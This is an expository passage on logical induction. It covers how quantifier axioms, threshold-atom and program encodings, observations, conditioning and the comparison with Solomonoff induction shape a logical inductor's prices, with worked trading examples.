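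Each group is a pattern with infinitely many instances. "If for all x, P(x), then P(3)" and "if for all x, P(x), then P(4)" are separate sentences and may appear on different days. A finite list therefore gives "for all" only part of its usual meaning.

Specializing a sentence can also turn a truth into a falsehood if the wrong variable is substituted. The sentence "for all x, there exists a y different from x" is true wherever there are at least two things. Replacing x with y gives "there exists a y different from y", which is never true. Enderton's specialization axiom excludes such replacements. If a deductive process listed the axiom without this restriction along with the theorems of arithmetic, the listed sentences would contradict each other, and no plausible worlds would remain.

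Enderton proves that a sentence is provable from a theory exactly when it follows by truth tables alone from the theory's axioms and the logical axioms together. So the logical axioms cover all the reasoning about quantifiers that a theorem can depend on.

One direction of the proof follows from the system's only rule of inference, *modus ponens*, which takes A and "if A then B" and concludes B. Any truth assignment that makes both premises true also makes B true, so an assignment that makes all the axioms true makes every step of a proof true.

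For the other direction, suppose that every truth assignment that fits the axioms makes a sentence A true. By the *compactness theorem*, some finite number of the axioms, G₁ to Gₖ, already force A to be true. Then "if G₁, then if G₂, ... then if Gₖ, then A" is true under every truth assignment, so it is also a logical axiom. We can then derive A by applying modus ponens k times, once with each G.

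### A trade that depends on an axiom

Let P be some property of numbers. Suppose that "P(3)" costs 40 cents and "for all x, P(x)" costs 60 cents. These prices are incoherent, because a claim can't be more probable than one of its consequences. A trader buys one share of "P(3)" and sells one share of "for all x, P(x)", receiving 20 cents overall. Here is what the position is worth in each kind of world:

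| For all x, P(x) | P(3) | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.20 + 1 − 1 = +$0.20 |
| false | true | 0.20 + 1 = +$1.20 |
| false | false | +$0.20 |
| true | false | 0.20 − 1 = −$0.80 |

The bottom row cannot be true of numbers, but it gives values to two different atoms, so it is plausible as long as nothing on the list excludes it. While it is plausible, the trader's worst plausible value is −80 cents. The specialization axiom "if for all x, P(x), then P(3)" is false in the bottom row and true in the other three. Once the axiom appears on the list, it excludes the bottom row, and the position is worth at least 20 cents in every plausible world, even if the list never settles either sentence.

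Now suppose that the prices never change, the axiom appears on day 11 and the trader makes the same trade every day. After day 10, the worst plausible value of the trader's holdings is −$8. After day 11 it is +$2.20, and it then rises by 20 cents a day. The trader's plausible losses never exceed $8 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor over this deductive process can't keep these prices forever.

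If the axiom never appears and nothing on the list implies it, the worst plausible value falls by 80 cents a day without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market. The criterion then even requires the reasoner to give the bottom row some probability. The sentence "for all x, P(x), and not P(3)" is true in some plausible world every day, so if its price stayed at zero, another trader could exploit the market by collecting free shares of it.

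### Complete deductive processes

The sentences that a logical inductor's deductive process eventually lists therefore determine whether its probabilities fit the meaning of quantifiers in the long run. D∞ is the set of all sentences that ever appear on the list. A deductive process is *complete* for a theory if the propositionally consistent worlds that make everything in D∞ true are exactly those that make all the theory's axioms true, including the axioms of first-order logic.

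The standard example, in which Dₙ contains the theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters, is complete for Peano arithmetic. A program can produce each list, because there are only finitely many strings of at most n characters and it can check which ones are proofs. Each list includes the previous one, because a proof short enough for day n is also short enough for day n + 1. The method is far too slow to be practical, because even an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^17 strings of up to ten characters.

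An axiom counts as a one-line proof of itself, so it appears no later than the day whose number equals its length in characters. If we write ∀ for "for all" and → for "if ... then", the axiom in the trading example becomes ∀xP(x)→P(3), which has 11 characters. In an actual language of arithmetic it would be longer, since P would stand for some formula. Other theorems can appear later than their length suggests, because their proofs can be much longer than the theorems themselves. The shortest proof known to Enderton of "for all x and y, if x = y then y = x" is a sequence of 17 formulas.

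A complete process can list only axioms, one a day, as long as every axiom eventually appears. By Enderton's result, a theorem is true in every plausible world once the axioms used in its proof are on the list, even if the theorem itself isn't. Two complete processes for the same theory may therefore rule out a given absurd world on very different days, but they leave the same worlds in the end.

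For Peano arithmetic, the worlds that remain are its *completions*. Each completion assigns true or false to every sentence of arithmetic, and these assignments are together consistent with the axioms. By a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, each completion describes a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. Gaifman's account of coherent probabilities uses the same structures. In every such structure, "for all x, P(x)" implies P(3). However, P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on can all be true in a structure where "for all x, P(x)" is false.

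### Are quantifiers relations between variables?

The language of arithmetic contains "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", but logical induction treats only the first three as relations between atoms, which are its true-or-false variables. Every plausible world respects those three from the first day. A quantified sentence is another atom, and it has no relation to the others until sentences on the list supply one.

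In their slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues make this division explicit. They define the language as one of propositional logic, the logic of atoms and connectives, and give "First Order Logic + Peano Arithmetic" only as an example of a set of axioms.

This affects how one should set up a problem. Suppose we tell a logical inductor that every reading from a thermometer is below 40 degrees. That gives it the value of one atom, so some plausible worlds still put the third reading at 50 degrees until the list also contains "if every reading is below 40 degrees, then the third reading is below 40 degrees" or something that implies it. If there are only a few readings, it may be simpler to list a separate claim about each one without a quantifier.

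Traders can use more than the connectives, because the program that writes a trader's formulas can examine the text of a sentence. It can recognise "P(3)" as an instance of "for all x, P(x)" before the axiom that links them appears. If a trader bets on many such pairs, with a different property each time, the axioms will arrive one after another, and each will rule out the worlds in which a past bet loses. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must eventually stop offering such a trader a profit on new pairs, even while the worlds in which the new bets lose are still plausible.

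## Why, and how, is a problem first put into true-or-false variables?

Much of what people want to predict has more than two possible values. Tomorrow's temperature can take any of infinitely many values, and a variable in a computer program may hold any of billions. Logical induction needs true-or-false atoms about these values, such as "the temperature is below 20 degrees".

### Where the framework relies on true and false

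The 2016 definitions use truth values in the payoff of a share, in the value of a portfolio and in the list of what the reasoner knows, but only part of this use is essential.

A share pays $1 or nothing, but a central step in the construction of a logical inductor would still work if it paid an unknown amount from $0 to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any day's trade there are prices at which the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0. The trader can't gain from this, because no share is ever worth more than $1 or less than $0, and that is also true of a share worth 60 cents. The two-valued payoff is therefore a convenience, but the payoff must have known limits. If a share paid $1 per degree and the temperature had no known maximum, no price would be high enough to rule out a gain for the buyer.

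Valuing portfolios is harder. To find prices, the algorithm tries one candidate after another and computes what the day's trade would be worth in every relevant world. It also has to find each trader's worst plausible loss to hold traders to a budget. Both tasks are finite because each sentence is either true or false, so a trade in ten sentences involves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of truth values, whereas numerical payoffs would allow infinitely many combinations.

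If those payoffs were unrelated, this would do no harm, because a portfolio's value is a weighted sum of payoffs and so is highest and lowest when every payoff is 0 or 1. But when the payoffs depend on each other, its highest and lowest values can occur at payoffs between 0 and 1, and finding them takes another method, such as linear programming for relations like Z = X + Y. The framework needs a procedure that always finishes and finds a portfolio's worst plausible value. Checking each combination of truth values is a simple one, but others are possible.

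The reasoner receives its knowledge as sentences on the list, and each sentence excludes the worlds where it is false. The definition of exploitation requires only a set of plausible worlds for each day, so in principle the information could come in another form, as long as it still excluded worlds. "A has a 70% chance" excludes neither the worlds where A is true nor those where A is false, so we can't state the probabilities of a Gaussian (a bell curve) as logical relations between atoms.

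People who use SAT solvers face a similar restriction. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a truth assignment that makes a given logical sentence true. Abío, Mayer-Eichberger and Stuckey (2020), in *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT*, note that such solvers can't directly handle variables that aren't true or false, so users must translate numerical problems first. These translations, called *encodings*, consist of atoms and logical sentences, so they also work for logical induction.

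### Threshold atoms

Let x be a temperature in degrees, and write X₁₀ for the atom "x is below 10". This is a *threshold atom*. With X₂₀ and X₃₀ as well, there are eight truth assignments, but only four of them describe a possible temperature:

| X₁₀ | X₂₀ | X₃₀ | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | below 10 |
| false | true | true | at least 10, below 20 |
| false | false | true | at least 20, below 30 |
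| false | false | false | 30 or more |

The other four are impossible. In one of them, x is below 10 but not below 20. Two *ordering constraints* exclude all four: "if X₁₀, then X₂₀" and "if X₂₀, then X₃₀". We don't need "if X₁₀, then X₃₀", because it follows from the other two. In general, n thresholds need only n − 1 constraints, which leave n + 1 of the 2ⁿ truth assignments. For 40 thresholds, 39 constraints reduce about a trillion assignments to 41.

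Without the ordering constraints, the three atoms are as unrelated as "it is raining" and "7 is prime". The numbers 10 and 20 are just parts of the atoms' names, and the rules for connectives don't depend on names. So a world where x is below 10 but not below 20 stays plausible until the list excludes it. The same is true of a world where "for all x, P(x)" is true and "P(3)" is false.

Thresholds also describe intervals. "x is at least 10 and below 20" can be written as "X₂₀ and not X₁₀". If the prices are coherent, the price of this sentence is the price of X₂₀ minus the price of X₁₀.

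The SAT literature calls this the *order encoding*, and there are two common alternatives. The *direct encoding* has one atom for each exact value, such as "x = 17". The *logarithmic encoding* has one atom for each binary digit of x. Here is what each requires for a temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 40:

| Encoding | Atoms | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41 | At least one atom is true, and no two are: 821 sentences if we exclude each pair separately |
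| Order | 40 | 39 ordering constraints |
| Logarithmic | 6 | Exclude the values from 41 to 63, which six binary digits can also express |

The three encodings describe the same 41 temperatures, and traders can bet on compound sentences, so the same bets are available in each, but the sentences differ in length. In the order encoding, "x is below 20" is a single atom. In the direct encoding, it is 20 atoms joined with "or". In the logarithmic encoding, it is "the 32s digit is 0, and either the 16s digit is 0 or the 8s and 4s digits are both 0".

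A program can mix encodings. *Savile Row*, which prepares problems for SAT solvers, generates the direct encoding, the order encoding or both for a variable, depending on the constraints that involve it. According to *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023), having both takes 2d − 3 atoms for a variable with d values, or 79 for our thermometer. *Proteus* (2013) expresses an exact value with thresholds alone, by writing "x = v" as "x ≤ v and not x ≤ v − 1".

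The order encoding is the natural choice for a continuous quantity because we can start with thresholds that are far apart and add finer ones later. A direct encoding would need an atom for every real number.

### A relation between three quantities

Let x be the morning temperature, y the afternoon temperature, and z = y − x the rise. We want to state this equation as relations between threshold atoms for x, y and z.

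To show that the rise is small, we need the afternoon to be cool and the morning to be warm, because a low morning temperature makes the rise larger. So the rule "if X₂ and Y₉, then Z₇" is wrong, even though 9 − 2 = 7. If the morning is at 0 degrees and the afternoon at 8, then x is below 2 and y is below 9, but the rise is 8, which isn't below 7.

The valid rules come from combining inequalities in the right direction:

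- If x ≥ 2 and y < 9, then y − x < 9 − 2 = 7. So "if not X₂ and Y₉, then Z₇".
- If x < 2 and y ≥ 9, then y − x > 9 − 2 = 7. So "if X₂ and not Y₉, then not Z₇".

In the remaining two cases, the rise can fall on either side of 7:

| Morning | Afternoon | Is the rise below 7? |
|---|---|---|
| at least 2 | below 9 | Yes |
| below 2 | at least 9 | No |
| below 2 | below 9 | Open: from 0 to 8 the rise is 8, from 1 to 3 it is 2 |
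| at least 2 | at least 9 | Open: from 2 to 9 the rise is 7, from 5 to 10 it is 5 |

We can check the rules by writing the equation as y = x + z. "If X₂ and not Y₉, then not Z₇" is equivalent to "if X₂ and Z₇, then Y₉", which holds because adding x < 2 and z < 7 gives y < 9. The tempting rule follows the pattern that is valid for a sum, but puts the wrong quantity in the sum's place.

An invalid rule can do lasting damage because the reasoner treats everything on the list as true. Suppose the list contains "if X₂ and Y₉, then Z₇", and the temperature then rises from 0 to 8 degrees during the day. Once X₂ and Y₉ are on the list, every plausible world makes Z₇ true, and a logical inductor will come to price it near $1, although the rise of 8 degrees makes it false. If someone then reports the actual rise, adding "not Z₇" to the list, no plausible world remains and the criterion no longer constrains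 the prices.

The valid rules hold for every pair of thresholds: if x is at least a and y is below b, then z is below b − a, and if x is below a and y is at least b, then z is at least b − a. But a finite grid of thresholds doesn't determine z exactly. Suppose the thresholds are whole degrees and the temperature goes from 3.5 in the morning to 8.5 in the afternoon, a rise of exactly 5. The atoms for x and y place the morning temperature between 3 and 4 and the afternoon temperature between 8 and 9. From "not X₃" and Y₉ we get Z₆, and from X₄ and "not Y₈" we get "not Z₄". No valid rule could settle Z₅ from these atoms, because they have the same values for a day that goes from 3.9 to 8.1, a rise of 4.2, as for one that goes from 3.1 to 8.9, a rise of 5.8.

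We therefore know each temperature to within one degree and the rise to within two. Thresholds every half degree would narrow the rise to between 4.5 and 5.5 degrees. But each pair of thresholds for x and y has two rules, so halving the spacing roughly quadruples the number of rules. With 40 thresholds each for x and y, there are 3,200 rules. The gaps also add up. If we know each of ten quantities to within a degree, we know their sum only to within ten degrees.

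If the temperatures are whole numbers, "below 4" means "at most 3", so X₄ and "not Y₈" imply that the rise is at least 8 − 3 = 5, which settles Z₅. The rules for real numbers remain valid, but they are one degree weaker than necessary.

Sums of many terms need extra atoms for partial sums such as z. Abío and colleagues save some of these atoms by using the same atom for thresholds that are always met together. For example, if u is 0, 1 or 2 and v is 0, 1, 2 or 3, then 2u + 5v is never 13, so "at most 12" and "at most 13" can share an atom. They also warn that a problem that is easy for a solver that handles numbers directly can become huge when encoded for a SAT solver.

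Logical induction also lets us avoid writing the rules by hand. Garrabrant and colleagues write an equation such as "Z = 2X + Y" as a single quantified sentence in the language of arithmetic, as they do with "f(3) < g(3)". We could list "Z = Y − X" in the same way. On its own, it is one more atom with no connection to Z₇. But if the deductive process is complete for a theory that includes arithmetic, the threshold rules eventually follow for every pair of thresholds that the language can name, though we no longer choose when they arrive.

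### A program as a set of atoms

A program's variables change as it runs, whereas an atom has one truth value in each world. Here is a three-line program whose input x is 0 or 1:

```
1   y = x + 1
2   if y = 2 then x = 0
3   y = x + y
```

"y = 2" could be true after line 1 and false after line 3, so each atom has to specify a line. Here x₀ is the input, y₁ is the value of y after line 1, x₂ is the value of x after line 2, and y₃ is the value of y after line 3. Line 1 doesn't change x, so x needs no new atoms there. Compilers use the same device, called *static single assignment form*. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) describes it as a step in finding faults in C programs. Each assignment creates a new version of the variable, and a logical formula then relates the versions.

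The possible values give nine atoms: two each for x₀, y₁ and x₂, and three for y₃, which could be 1, 2 or 3 as far as line 3 alone is concerned. These are the constraints:

| Source | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Line 1 | If x₀ = 0, then y₁ = 1. If x₀ = 1, then y₁ = 2. |
| Line 2 | If y₁ = 2, then x₂ = 0. If y₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0, then x₂ = 0. If y₁ = 1 and x₀ = 1, then x₂ = 1. |
| Line 3 | If x₂ = 0 and y₁ = 1, then y₃ = 1. If x₂ = 0 and y₁ = 2, then y₃ = 2. If x₂ = 1 and y₁ = 1, then y₃ = 2. If x₂ = 1 and y₁ = 2, then y₃ = 3. |
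| One value each | Exactly one atom is true for x₀, and likewise for y₁, x₂ and y₃. |

The last row is easy to forget because people assume that a variable has one value at a time. Without that row, y₁ would be both 1 and 2 in some plausible worlds.

Of the 512 truth assignments for the nine atoms, only two fit all the constraints, and they are the program's two possible runs:

| x₀ | y₁ | x₂ | y₃ |
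|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output is therefore never 3, although no single constraint rules this out. The reasoner can also use the constraints to work backwards from output to input. If it learns that the output was 2, the only plausible input is 1.

Real programs use larger numbers. A direct encoding of one 32-bit number would need about 4.3 billion atoms, but 32 are enough if each one stands for a binary digit. *CBMC* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes a checker of the same name that translates C programs into formulas bit by bit. One example is a nine-line function that computes the absolute value of a number. With a check for results that are too large to store, it becomes a formula with 221 atoms and 203 constraints. A SAT solver took about four milliseconds to find that the function fails for −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value is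 one more than the largest number that fits.

Loops are a problem because each round needs its own versions of the variables, so no finite set of atoms describes every run of a loop that may run forever. CBMC copies the loop's body a fixed number of times, and the formula covers only runs within that limit. In one example from Kroening and colleagues, CBMC finds no error when the limit is one round, but finds an error when the limit is two. For some loops, CBMC can also prove that no run needs more rounds than the limit.

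### When there are infinitely many atoms

A logical inductor doesn't need a limit on the number of rounds, because its list keeps growing. The deductive process can add the constraints for another round each day, so every round is eventually included, but the list contains only finitely many atoms on any day. We can treat a continuous quantity the same way, by adding a threshold at 20 degrees first, then at 10 and 30, then at 5, 15, 25 and 35, and so on.

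Formally, all these atoms belong to the language from the beginning, and every world gives each of them a value. But the reasoner doesn't need to keep track of them all, because an atom that doesn't appear in the list has no effect on which truth assignments fit the list. In the 2016 algorithm, a sentence can have a price above zero only if it occurs in the day's combined trades. A new atom therefore enters the reasoner's calculations when it first appears in the list or a trade, and the existing constraints can stay as they are. To insert a threshold at 15 degrees between 10 and 20, we add "if X₁₀, then X₁₅" and "if X₁₅, then X₂₀". The old constraint "if X₁₀, then X₂₀" is now redundant but still correct.

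Even with a threshold at every fraction and all the ordering constraints, some worlds don't describe an ordinary number. In one such world, "x is below 0.5" is true but "x is below a" is false for every fraction a smaller than 0.5, so x is less than 0.5 by an amount smaller than any positive fraction. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by defining a quantity's value in a world as the least upper bound of the numbers it reaches or exceeds there, which is 0.5 here. In another world, every threshold atom is false, so x is larger than any number. Listing an upper bound for x excludes that world.

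### From prices back to numbers

After replacing a quantity with atoms, we may still want a single number as a forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues define such a forecast for any *logically uncertain variable*, which is a formula that exactly one number satisfies, according to the theory the reasoner is working with. The reasoner may not know which number that is. For example, the formula may define the output of a program on the input 7, or a number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it isn't.

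Let X be such a variable with a value from 0 to 1. Its *expected value* with precision n is the average of n prices:

E(X) = (1/n) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/n") + … + P("X > (n−1)/n")]

Take n = 4, and suppose the prices are as follows:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | 0.9 |
| X > 1/4 | 0.6 |
| X > 1/2 | 0.3 |
| X > 3/4 | 0.1 |

The prices add up to 1.9, so the expected value is 1.9/4 = 0.475.

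Suppose we buy a quarter of a share of each sentence, for 47.5 cents in total. If X is 0.6, the first three sentences are true and the holdings are worth 75 cents. If X is 0.2, only the first is true and they are worth 25 cents. In every world consistent with the theory, the holdings are worth X dollars, rounded up to the next quarter. With n thresholds, the rounding error is at most 1/n. So by combining shares that each pay $1 or nothing, we can approximate a share that pays X dollars as closely as we like.

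A more obvious definition would divide the range into intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the price of "X lies in this interval", and add the results. If the prices above are coherent, they give the four intervals probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 on X = 0. The sum is 0 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. This is lower than 0.475 because this definition rounds X down instead of up, and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows.

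Garrabrant and colleagues reject the interval definition because a logical inductor's prices needn't be coherent on any particular day. The reasoner may not yet have worked out that X has only one value, and may price all four intervals at 90 cents. The interval definition then gives (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) × 0.9 = 1.35, even though X is at most 1. An average of prices always lies between 0 and 1, however incoherent the prices are.

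"Logical Induction" uses n thresholds on day n, so the precision improves daily. The paper calls this choice fairly arbitrary. It proves that the expected value of each variable converges to a limit. For a variable that is 1 if a sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, is true and 0 otherwise, the expected value approaches the sentence's price.

The restriction to values from 0 to 1 is mostly a matter of notation, because we can rescale any quantity with known bounds. If a temperature t lies between −20 and 40 degrees, then X = (t + 20)/60 lies between 0 and 1, and the four sentences in the table become "t is above −20", "above −5", "above 10" and "above 25". An expected value of 0.475 for X corresponds to 60 × 0.475 − 20 = 8.5 degrees. We can't rescale a quantity without known bounds this way.

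Expected values also satisfy linear relations in the long run. If the theory proves that the rise in temperature is the afternoon temperature minus the morning temperature, and all three have known bounds, then the expected rise gets arbitrarily close to the difference between the two expected temperatures. This holds even if the reasoner never learns any of the three values.

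## What counts as an observation, and how do beliefs respond to it?

An observation is a sentence on the deductive process's list. The list can hold sentences of any kind, so we can read the list narrowly or broadly.

### Theorems, constraints and measurements

Garrabrant and colleagues mostly think of the list as a record of theorems, and their reasoner tries to predict the results of a slow theorem prover. But a prover wouldn't supply the ordering constraints on threshold atoms, such as "if X₁₀, then X₂₀", which come from the person modeling the temperature. Nor would it supply a report that it was below 20 degrees at noon. On a wider reading, the list holds everything the reasoner should take for granted, including axioms, constraints that describe a problem and facts about the world.

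The algorithm does not distinguish between these. If we number the atoms, it receives only entries such as "atom 8517 is false" and "atom 92305 or atom 19666 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the atoms could be the bits of a webcam image. Or some atoms could be webcam bits and others sentences of arithmetic, so that one reasoner learns about the world and mathematics together. They leave this idea to later work.

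Measurements need more care than theorems. Consistent axioms never yield contradictory theorems, but two thermometers in the same room may show 20 and 21 degrees. If we list "the temperature is below 20.5" because of the first and its negation because of the second, no plausible world remains and the criterion allows any prices. It is safer to list what each instrument showed, since "the first thermometer shows 20" and "the second thermometer shows 21" can both be true. If we trust each thermometer to within a degree, we can add rules that put the temperature between 19 and 21 and between 20 and 22, and therefore between 20 and 21. We can't list "the thermometer is right 95% of the time", because a probability excludes no world. The reasoner has to learn the error rate from later entries.

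Observations of a changing world also need dates. A sentence never leaves the list, and an atom has only one truth value in each world, so "the sky is blue" can't be true at noon and false at midnight. A dated sentence, such as "the sky is blue at noon on Monday", can stay on the list even after the sky changes.

### Does the list have to be computable?

The 2016 definition requires a single program that produces the list for any day. A theorem prover is such a program, but nobody has a program that prints next year's thermometer readings. Although any finite record is computable, because a program can contain it, the definition concerns the whole infinite sequence.

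To set the prices for day n, the algorithm itself uses only the lists up to day n, so it could read each list as it arrives instead of computing it. The proof that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices still works, because it limits gains and losses day by day using the same lists. The prices can then be computed from the day number and the lists received so far, but perhaps not from the day number alone, so they may not form a "market" in the paper's sense.

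Traders are also worse off betting on webcam images than on theorems, because they see only prices. With theorems, a trader can run the prover itself, slowly, to find out which of its old bets the list has settled.

Some of the paper's results still hold after this change. Prices still converge, their limits are still coherent, and open sentences still don't end up at 0 or 1. The proofs of these results work for any consistent list because the traders they use either watch only prices or start trading on a fixed day written into their program.

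In the proof that a logical inductor learns frequencies, such as 10% for each digit of pi, the trader reruns the deductive process to see which bets are still open, so that it never has more than one share at risk. The paper's proof that a logical inductor learns to predict theorems uses the same trader, but a simpler one would work there. It could buy a share of a theorem when the price is low and sell it once the price has risen, without running the deductive process.

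We can also give the list to the traders. The algorithm already runs their programs, so it can supply each program with the entries so far. The frequency proof then works much as before, provided the frequency also holds for subsequences chosen using the list.

### Betting on the colour of the sky

A small example shows how an observation affects a trader and the prices. On day 1, the list includes the statement that the sky at noon on Monday is blue or green, but not both. A trader buys 6 shares of "the sky is blue" at 70 cents, and 3.5 more the next day at 80 cents. On day 3, "the sky is blue" appears on the list.

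| After day | Shares held | Total spent | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $4.20 | −$4.20 | +$1.80 |
| 2 | 9.5 | $7.00 | −$7.00 | +$2.50 |
| 3 | 9.5 | $7.00 | +$2.50 | +$2.50 |

The observation rules out every world with a green sky, so both values become a profit of $2.50. If the list had included "the sky is green" instead, both would have become a loss of $7.00.

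If "the sky is green" costs 25 cents on day 2, the two prices add up to $1.05, even though the list has included since day 1 the statement that exactly one of the sentences is true. The criterion allows this mistake on any particular day, but doesn't allow it to persist forever.

The price of "the sky is blue" doesn't have to jump to $1 on day 3 either, but it does have to rise. If it stayed at 80 cents, a trader that bought one share a day would exploit the market. The trader's total gain is the sum of the daily gaps between the price and $1, so this sum must be finite. Gaps of 1/k² dollars on the kth day after the observation are small enough, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Gaps of 1/k dollars are too large, because although 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is only about 7.5 after a thousand days, it eventually passes any limit.

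The condition sets no deadline. A price that stays at 80 cents for a million days and then goes to $1 gives the trader $200,000, which is still finite.

### Conditioning on a sentence

The reasoner can also take in evidence without changing the list by *conditioning* its prices. The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. If "rain" costs 40 cents and "rain and wind" costs 10 cents, the price of "wind" given "rain" is 10/40, or 25 cents.

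This ratio is the fair price for a bet on wind that is called off if it doesn't rain. A trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. It buys one share of "rain and wind" for 10 cents and sells a quarter of a share of rain, also for 10 cents:

| Weather | Value of the position |
|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 1 − 0.25 = +$0.75 |
| Rain, no wind | −$0.25 |
| No rain | $0 |

If it rains, the position is worth the same as a share of wind bought for 25 cents.

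Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we condition a logical inductor's prices on B every day, the result is again a logical inductor, over the original theory with B added as an axiom. The called-off bets suggest why. If a trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could copy each of its trades with called-off bets at the original prices. The copy would be worth the same wherever B is true and nothing elsewhere, so it would exploit the original market. (The full proof also has to keep the copied trades continuous when the price of B is close to zero.)

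The theorem also covers an infinite sequence of sentences B₁, B₂, B₃, …, where the prices on day n are conditioned on the first n sentences. We can therefore start with a logical inductor built without any axioms of arithmetic and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a few more each day.

However, the theorem requires the sequence of evidence to be efficiently computable. The copying trader has to write "B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ" into its formulas on day n, and there may be no efficient program that can do that for a webcam feed. A finite record is fine, because the trader's program can contain it. An endless random feed also causes a second problem, because the price of the whole record approaches zero and conditioning divides by that price.

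Conditional prices can also be strange on a particular day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" has a price of 12 cents and B has a price of 1 cent, because the reasoner hasn't yet learned how the sentences are related. Dividing the first price by the second would give a conditional price of $12, so they cap it at $1. They also set the conditional price to $1 when B's price is zero. In their algorithm, most sentences have a price of zero on any given day because they aren't in the belief state. Conditioning on one of them gives every sentence a price of $1, including both "it is windy" and "it is not windy".

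Adding B to the list and conditioning on B both give a logical inductor over the extended theory, but their prices may differ, because two logical inductors can disagree forever about sentences the theory leaves open. Conditioning is better suited to "what if" questions because the reasoner keeps its original prices, so it can price wind given rain and wind given no rain on the same day. A sentence added to the list stays there even if it turns out to be a mistake.

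### How this differs from a Bayesian update

A coherent reasoner also conditions by taking a ratio, but it is logically omniscient, so its ratios are immediately right for every sentence. Suppose it knows that rain makes the street wet and that a wet street is slippery. As soon as it learns that it is raining, it becomes certain that the street is slippery.

A logical inductor responds to a new observation in stages. Once the two rules and "it is raining" are on the list, every plausible world has a slippery street. This changes the value of traders' portfolios at once, but the price of "the street is slippery" may take longer to adjust. In the 2016 algorithm, the list affects prices only through the traders. A new entry changes how much each trader can still afford to lose, and the algorithm then sets prices in response to the bets they can afford.

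A Bayesian reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0 can never raise that probability by conditioning. A logical inductor can recover from a price of zero, because it sets each day's prices anew in response to the traders rather than rescaling the previous day's prices.

A logical inductor's prices can also change when nothing new has appeared on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory before Einstein developed general relativity. When general relativity explained the discrepancy, scientists counted this as strong support for it. An ideal Bayesian would have considered every possible theory from the start and used the evidence as soon as it arrived, so an old observation could never raise a new theory's probability.

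A logical inductor's algorithm includes more traders each day, and a new trader may detect a pattern in old data. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a solution only in a weak sense. The algorithm finds its "theories" by going through all efficient methods of detecting patterns, which does little to explain how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

### Learning from a stream of bits

To study learning from data, we can add new atoms b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms don't mention. Each atom stands for one observed bit and is true if the bit is 1. The string 01101 becomes the sentence "not b₁ and b₂ and b₃ and not b₄ and b₅".

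Suppose a market treats these bits as tosses of a fair coin forever, so that the sentence for any string of n bits costs 1/2ⁿ dollars. A trader buys one share of "b₁" on day 1, one of "b₁ and b₂" on day 2, and so on. It pays 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and never spends more than $1 in total. If the list never rules out a world where every bit is 1, the trader's shares could be worth n dollars after n days, so the trader exploits the market.

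A logical inductor must therefore reserve some probability for the pattern "all ones". Suppose that, after unlimited thinking, its probability for "the first n bits are all 1" falls towards 1% as n grows, but never below it. The probability for n + 1 bits divided by the probability for n bits then approaches 1. This ratio is the probability that the next bit is 1 after n ones in a row, so a long enough run of ones makes the inductor almost certain that the next bit will be 1.

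The same happens with more complicated patterns. The benchmark is a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In it, a computer that can run any program reads its program from tosses of a fair coin and prints bits. The *universal semimeasure* M gives each string the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. M is only a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits may add up to less than 1.

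Simple sequences get a high probability under M. If a 100-bit program prints an endless sequence, the coin produces that program with probability 1/2^100. Every opening stretch of the sequence, even one a million bits long, therefore gets at least this probability. Treating the bits of the sequence as fair coin tosses would give the million-bit stretch a probability of 1/2^1,000,000.

Let P∞ be the limit that a logical inductor's price for a sentence approaches. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ *dominates* M, meaning that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string s,

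P∞(s) > C × M(s)

The constant C depends on the logical inductor but not on the string. With the logarithmic penalty that Beygelzimer and colleagues use for their market, the total penalty for P∞ exceeds that for M by less than ln(1/C), however long the string is.

For example, if C = 1/1,000 and the sequence comes from the 100-bit program, the total penalty is below 100 × ln 2 + ln 1,000, or about 76.2. Each time P∞ gives the actual next bit a probability of at most one half, the penalty grows by at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so this can happen fewer than 110 times in the whole infinite sequence.

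However, no constant makes M dominate P∞. P∞ gives a positive probability to all the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, but M does not. If we number the sentences of arithmetic and treat their truth values as a string of bits, the probability that M gives to the first n axioms all being true goes to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues give this as the reason one can't get good beliefs about arithmetic just by conditioning M on more axioms each day.

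Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* describes Solomonoff's method as uncomputable and Garrabrant's as computable. But the dominance theorem is about limiting prices, which no program can compute exactly either. A program can compute the price on any given day, but we can't tell from the theorem how close that price is to its limit. The predictions in the example also come from conditioning the limiting prices on the observed bits, as if the reasoner had finished thinking before the first bit arrived.

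### One list or every list

A market satisfies the criterion relative to a particular list, so we can tailor a market to one list. Suppose that list includes "the sky is blue" on day 3. We could run the algorithm on a private copy of it and ignore the sentences that actually arrive. The resulting prices would satisfy the criterion relative to the private copy, but not relative to the real list if that list includes "the sky is green" instead.

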